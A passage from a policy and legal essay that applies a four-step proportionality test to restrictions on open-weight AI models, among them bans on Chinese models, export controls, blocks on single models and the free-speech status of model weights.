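In that case, the Treasury had tried to hinder Iran's nuclear programme by barring British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank. The aim was important, but the court struck down the order because it singled out one bank for a risk that comparable banks also posed.

The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction on expression is "necessary in a democratic society", and it gives national governments some latitude, particularly over security. Under EU law, restrictions on the freedom to conduct a business must also be proportionate, so a developer could challenge a ban without proving that model weights are speech.

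In the United States, that question could decide the case. If a law restricts only business, judges normally ask whether it is a rational way to pursue a legitimate purpose, and almost any ban would pass. If it restricts speech because of its content, they apply strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling reason and must tailor the law narrowly to it, much like the necessity step. If it restricts speech only as a side effect, they apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than necessary.

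American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Blocking the release of model weights would be a prior restraint if the weights are speech.

American courts do not usually add a separate balancing step. A ban could therefore be lawful in the United States and still harm honest users far more than its benefits justified.

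The table shows how five measures would probably fare under the four-step test.

| Measure | Legitimate aim? | Effective? | Necessary? | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all open-weight models | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Ban on US businesses using Chinese open models | Depends on the purpose | Not against misuse | No | Doubtful |
| Export controls on weights | Yes | Against misuse, only if they cover publication | Only if limited to dangerous models | Depends on the licence terms |
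| Block on one model that failed a test | Yes | Yes, if no equivalent is public | Yes, if no safer version would do | Usually |
| Ban on tools built for one crime | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### A ban on all open-weight models

Preventing mass deaths is as strong an aim as a government can have, but it is less certain that a general prohibition would achieve it. The ban would not affect models already in circulation, and attackers could download new ones from countries without a ban. It would still keep some future models from people who could not build their own, and a measure can pass the effectiveness step without solving the whole problem.

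A general ban fails the necessity test because a narrower restriction could give the same protection. Suppose developers plan to publish 1,000 models in a year, and ten of them could help someone cause mass deaths. If regulators tested every model and caught nine of the ten, they would miss one that a general ban would have stopped. Dangerous abilities are likely to be concentrated in the most capable models, however. If all ten were among the top 50, the government could stop them by holding back only those 50, and developers could still publish the other 950.

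The ban would also do more harm than good, because it would take local models from clinics and researchers, in most cases without making anyone safer. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede domestic open-weight development the greatest single potential threat to America's lead in AI. Preventing a pandemic matters more than that lead, but it does not justify giving up the lead to ban models that could not help cause a pandemic.

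### A ban on American businesses using Chinese models

The case for banning American businesses from using Chinese open models depends on the ban's purpose. Officials have raised concerns about hacking, stolen technology, hidden flaws and the transfer of data to China, and a ban that helps with one of these may do nothing about another.

If the purpose is to stop misuse, the ban fails on effectiveness, because criminals would keep their copies.

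The risk that data will reach China is a better reason to restrict Chinese apps than to restrict Chinese model weights. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove its software, including from other companies' applications. According to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), the reason was that sensitive federal data might reach China. This could happen if an employee typed such data into DeepSeek's own service. A model downloaded to an agency's servers sends no data to its developer unless the surrounding software sends it.

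The same distinction limits how far the most relevant American precedent applies. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The justices relied mainly on the danger that China could collect data on some 170 million American users. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own computers does not create that danger.

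A ban would do more to protect against hidden flaws, since it would keep a faulty Chinese model out of the products that pharmacies and banks use. But a security test would also keep it out, and would catch faulty American models too. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, whatever their origin, and admitting those that pass. China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass its content checks before offering a model to the public there.

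Just Security points to the International Trade Commission as a remedy for stolen technology. This US agency can block imports of a product after investigating a complaint. A complaint would require evidence against a particular company, whereas a ban on all Chinese models would also punish developers that had copied nothing. The Treasury lost *Bank Mellat* because of this kind of mismatch between a measure and its aim.

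Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A ban on Chinese models would therefore place a heavy burden on American companies that need a very capable model on their own machines, because for them it would come close to a general prohibition on open-weight models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls a categorical ban "imprudent and short-sighted".

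The US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In the spring, officials came close to a related step, adding DeepSeek to the Entity List. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reports that an interagency panel approved the addition, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A court could reasonably doubt how urgent a danger is if the government will tolerate it for diplomatic reasons.

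Restrictions on the government's own purchases are easier to defend, because an agency that declines to buy a product leaves everyone else free to use it. China's commerce ministry still called the order to federal agencies discriminatory, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The Office of Senator Cotton has published a proposal to extend such rules to all federal contractors. That would restrict private companies much more, particularly if it covered work they did for other customers.

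Two proposals in Congress show how a government purchasing rule can also affect private companies. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop agencies from buying software that relies on restricted Chinese models. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would also cover derivative models, including those made by fine-tuning or distilling a listed model. Under that section, an American company that adapted Qwen for medical billing might lose its military customers, even if the adapted model had passed every security test. Zhou thinks such rules may lead companies that serve federal agencies, defence contractors or regulated industries to rely less on Chinese models.

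### Export controls on weights

An export control requires a licence to send a technology abroad. Posting a file on a public website makes it available abroad, so an export control on open weights is in practice a control on publication.

American officials avoided this problem in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned four months later. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule put the weights of advanced models trained on American-controlled hardware under export controls, unless the developer made them public. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to one foreign hospital, but it needed none to publish them worldwide. CSIS warned that this would encourage other countries to turn to open models as a way around the rule.

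The exemption makes sense if the control is meant to keep secret weights from a foreign army, but it makes the control useless against someone who misuses a published model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that lawyers and policy analysts had noticed this gap by January 2025, and that nobody had found a workable way to close it.

Removing the exemption would close the gap, but developers would then need a licence under the export rule to publish. That requirement could pass the necessity test if it covered only models with particular dangerous abilities. If it covered every model above a certain size, it would have the same weakness as the broader bans. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

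China's commerce and science ministries took a different approach on 16 October 2026, when they proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but excludes technology that is already public and access through websites, apps and APIs. One stated purpose is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

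This design suits the effectiveness step fairly well because it concentrates on transfers after which a developer may lose control and does not try to recall files people already have. Its treatment of new open releases is less clear. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that the draft offers them automatic licences, and that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration process by 22 October. If officials approve every application, the rule will not stop a dangerous release, though they will learn what developers are about to publish. If officials can refuse applications, they need a published standard for doing so. Without one, they could use a safety rule to keep the best models from foreign competitors.

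### A block on one model

Blocking a general-purpose model that has failed a safety test is more likely to be proportionate than any other measure that stops such a model's release. The evidence of danger is about that specific model, and every other developer remains free to publish.

The regulator would still have to show that the test measured a capability attackers could use, and that attackers could not get the same help from a model already in circulation. It would also have to consider whether the developer could remove the danger by filtering the training data or deleting a module. If a staged release would give hospitals enough time to prepare, a permanent ban would go further than necessary. The balance of interests usually favours a ban, because the developer can still sell access to the closed model while the ban is in force.

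A 1979 American case is a close comparison. A federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, but that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case later that year, after other people published similar information.

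The judge accepted that severe, irreversible harm can justify stopping publication even when its probability is uncertain. The case also shows that such an order can quickly lose its purpose. If another developer publishes an equally dangerous model, the regulator should lift the block unless it can show that releasing the blocked model would still add a significant risk.

### A ban on tools built for one crime

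A tool built to commit a crime is easier to ban, because the ban takes little from honest users. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, takes this approach to AI tools for making child sexual abuse images. The offence in the bill covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering an image generator designed for this purpose, and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

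The ban gives hosting sites a clear reason to delete the tools and lets police arrest a supplier before finding each image, though it would not remove every copy. Existing laws against the images apply only after someone has made them. General-purpose image models stay legal, so the ban also meets the tests of necessity and balance.

This targeted ban is weakest where it has to distinguish a tool built to make abuse images from one that is merely able to make them. If prosecutors treated every model with that ability as an illegal tool, the ban would cover most image models. Safety researchers also need to be able to check, without risking prosecution, whether ordinary models can make such images. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers do this.

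An American version would need more careful drafting. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images that appeared to show children, partly because making them involved no real child. The First Amendment doesn't protect obscene images, so a law limited to tools for making those would be more likely to survive a challenge.

### Whether weights are speech

The American dispute over model weights goes back to the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm he called Snuffle. Export rules required a licence from the State Department, and Bernstein sued after the department refused permission for both the program and a paper about it.

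He won in the district court and again before a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the court ruled again. The panel's decision, which many programmers remember as establishing that "code is speech," therefore has no legal force.

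Other courts adopted some of its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. A court could take the same approach to a model that helps people make weapons.

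Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. A programmer can learn an idea by reading code, but even an expert cannot read billions of numbers that way, and people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make every padlock speech. In a later Lawfare article, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that a law can restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, whatever the weights might express.

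Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues nearly the opposite. Paradis says the algorithms that run a language model are instructions, which courts let governments regulate more freely, while the weights are data that represent an enormous collection of human speech. Developers choose what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court has protected similar choices by newspapers and social media companies.

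Paradis also points out that nobody can read the pits on a CD, yet the First Amendment protects the recording. This is a good reply to the claim that speech must be readable, but a less convincing comparison with weights. A CD reproduces a particular performance, while a model can help with a task that nobody described in its training data, such as finding a new flaw in a hospital's software. A law aimed at that ability has little to do with the developer's editorial choices.

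The answers people receive from a model have a stronger claim to protection than its weights do. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech and that it would be worse to let the government decide what a model may tell people. Rozenshtein accepts that restricting weights could sometimes violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, but notes that most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights. Blocking the release of the weights while leaving the closed service running would therefore restrict users much less than banning the model itself.

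The two sides disagree less about narrow measures than about broad ones. Rozenshtein thinks there is no general right to publish weights, while Paradis accepts that laws can survive strict scrutiny in national security cases. A temporary block on a model that tests had linked to biological weapons might survive under either view. A general prohibition would almost certainly fail strict scrutiny but might pass if judges treated weights as ordinary products. The dispute therefore matters most for general prohibitions, which have the least justification.

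In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a US Supreme Court case on film licensing, provides a model for such protections. The Court required censors to decide quickly and to go to court themselves if they wanted to stop a film, and it required a prompt ruling from the court that heard the case.

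If these rules applied to weights, an official could not block a model simply by never answering the developer. The rules would also require clear standards, which are worthwhile even if Rozenshtein is right, because an official who can refuse a licence for safety reasons may be tempted to refuse one for political reasons. Paradis describes how Chinese regulators audit models' training data and answers for unwelcome ideas. A rule that let American officials consider only a stated list of dangerous abilities would make similar pressure harder to apply.

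If a model might help start a pandemic, its weights should not be released until a court has ruled. The court must therefore work quickly, and it may need to examine the most sensitive test results in private.

### The order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic itself argued in June 2026 that a restriction on AI was disproportionate. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person was in the United States. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

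The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the ability that worried the government. Anthropic also warned that the precedent could halt new releases by every leading developer. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) says the government imposed the controls because of the models' hacking abilities. The government later removed them.

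Anthropic argues that the order was ineffective. If an attacker could get the same help from GPT-5.5, switching off Fable 5 would protect almost nobody. The order also seems broader than necessary, because it treated a Canadian nurse the same as a foreign intelligence officer, and in practice it cut off Americans too. The government could have asked for stricter safeguards on hacking requests, or limited the most capable version to customers whose identity Anthropic had checked.

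The same reasoning seems to support open weights. The Next Web observed that Anthropic's argument in June was the same as the industry letter's in July, since both restrictions would take a capability away from people who obeyed the rules and leave it available elsewhere.

The argument also applies when the substitute is another open-weight model. If attackers can already download something equally useful, blocking the new model does little. The case is even stronger than Anthropic's, because nobody can suspend an attacker's access to the existing model. The argument is much weaker when the only substitute is closed. GPT-5.5 ran on a service that could refuse requests and exclude users, so an attacker who relied on it faced obstacles that published weights would remove.

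Waiting was also less risky in Anthropic's case, because the government could still have ordered the company to switch Fable 5 off if it later found evidence of serious attacks. An order may therefore be justified earlier for an open model than for a closed one with the same abilities.

But the order against Anthropic was more disruptive in another way, because customers had already built the models into their work. Blocking the release of open weights doesn't disrupt anyone's existing work, since nobody outside the developer has them yet. This is another reason to test open-weight models early, and to be more cautious about banning the use of those that businesses have already adopted.

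### Enforcement across borders

A ban can burden the people who obey it without affecting the people it targets. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* says that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. If 95 per cent of businesses but only 5 per cent of attackers obeyed a ban on Chinese models, the ban would mostly take the models away from security teams.

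A rule on publication is easier to enforce, because few companies can train the most capable models and the authorities know who they are. But each government can enforce it only against its own developers. The White House's framework of August 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation before release. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source as saying that China "doesn't care about that".

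An agreement between the United States and China would do much more, since most leading models come from those two countries. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. Just Security suggests going further and creating a neutral international agency whose test results every government would accept. Until a similar arrangement exists, a government that blocks a domestic model has to show that attackers could not get an equally dangerous one from abroad.

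### What a ban costs other countries

A ban by the United States or China also affects people in other countries, who have no say in the decision. A hospital in Kenya may depend on a Chinese open-weight model because it cannot afford an American service. If a ban stops the developer from publishing new models, the hospital can keep the old one but will not get a better one.

This possibility became more serious in 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that Chinese officials had discussed limits on overseas access, up to a ban on public release, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. In October its article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft export controls as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The automatic licences suggest that overseas access is still mostly open, but a country that relies on these models cannot be sure it will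 stay that way.

Closed access is a poor replacement for such a country because a foreign government can withdraw it. The June order cut foreign customers off from Fable 5, and they could not vote for the government that issued it. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and, according to Lawfare, promoted it as a model that any enterprise could download and run without regard to borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen, the day after that. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free from "the risk of export controls".

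Published weights do not make a country fully independent either. Sharma compares China's strategy to Huawei's expansion in telecommunications, in which giving something away creates customers for related products. A city that runs a free model may still have to buy Chinese cloud services or technical support. But if relations worsen, it keeps a working copy of the model, unlike a customer of a closed service.

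Courts may give little weight to the harm a ban does abroad, because judges mainly protect people within their own jurisdiction. Legislators should still count it, for the same reason that they should count the harm a release does abroad. A Kenyan hospital could be the victim of ransomware that an American model made possible, but a ban could also take away the model it uses to find flaws in its computers.

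A government can reduce the harm to foreign users by arranging access for them before it restricts a release. It could guarantee that hospitals in allied countries will keep their access to a closed version, or let a trusted foreign institution hold a copy of the weights under contract. A guarantee is worth less than holding the weights, since a later government might break it, but extra copies increase the risk of a leak. A restriction with either arrangement would still be easier to justify than one that left foreign users without the model.

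### Whether the losers should be compensated

Nozick argued that the people a ban protects should compensate those it seriously disadvantages. The law usually requires less. American courts seldom require the government to pay compensation when it bans the sale of something. In Europe, a failure to compensate can count against a measure at the balance step, particularly when the measure takes property people already own. When Britain banned most private handguns in 1997, it paid owners for the ones they surrendered.

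Developers again have a weaker claim than users, because they keep their weights and can sell access. A clinic that has built its records system on an open model, and then has to replace it, is more like the handgun owner. Suppose a ban on Chinese models forces 5,000 small organisations to spend $40,000 each on a replacement:

5,000 × $40,000 = $200 million

If the government paid, the cost would fall on the public that the ban was supposed to benefit, and legislators would have to decide whether the ban was worth $200 million. Payment would make a ban more proportionate, but the ban would still be disproportionate if it did nothing to stop attackers or if a $20 million testing programme could replace it.

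The payments would also be hard to extend abroad. American taxpayers are unlikely to compensate a Kenyan hospital for a model that an American developer never published. For users abroad, continued access is a more realistic remedy than money.

### When a broad prohibition could pass

A prohibition on a whole class of capable models could be proportionate if tests could not reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. It would need to meet several conditions:

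- The models might contribute to deaths on a very large scale, and the evidence for this is more than speculation.
- Attackers cannot already download an equivalent, and the main countries that could publish one have accepted similar limits.
- The class is as narrow as the evidence allows, for example models above a certain level of biological ability.
- Filtering, staged release and better defences would leave too much of the danger in place.
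- People with a strong need for local use, including those abroad, have a workable alternative or receive help.
- The prohibition expires on a set date unless the government proves again that it is needed, and developers can challenge it quickly in court.

The presumption against releasing the most capable models could meet these conditions for biological weapons if a small number of countries cooperated. It could not meet them for phishing, because the harm is mostly reversible and a narrower response is available. For hospital ransomware, a temporary prohibition might meet them while clinics installed patches, but it would become harder to justify each month after that.

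A ban on all open-weight models, regardless of capability, would be necessary only if even small, cheap models could help cause a catastrophe. That becomes easier to imagine as training gets more efficient. But thousands of groups could then train such a model, and anyone could run it on a laptop, so the government would have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce the ban. More efficient training would therefore make the ban less effective and far more intrusive, even as it strengthened the argument that the ban is necessary.
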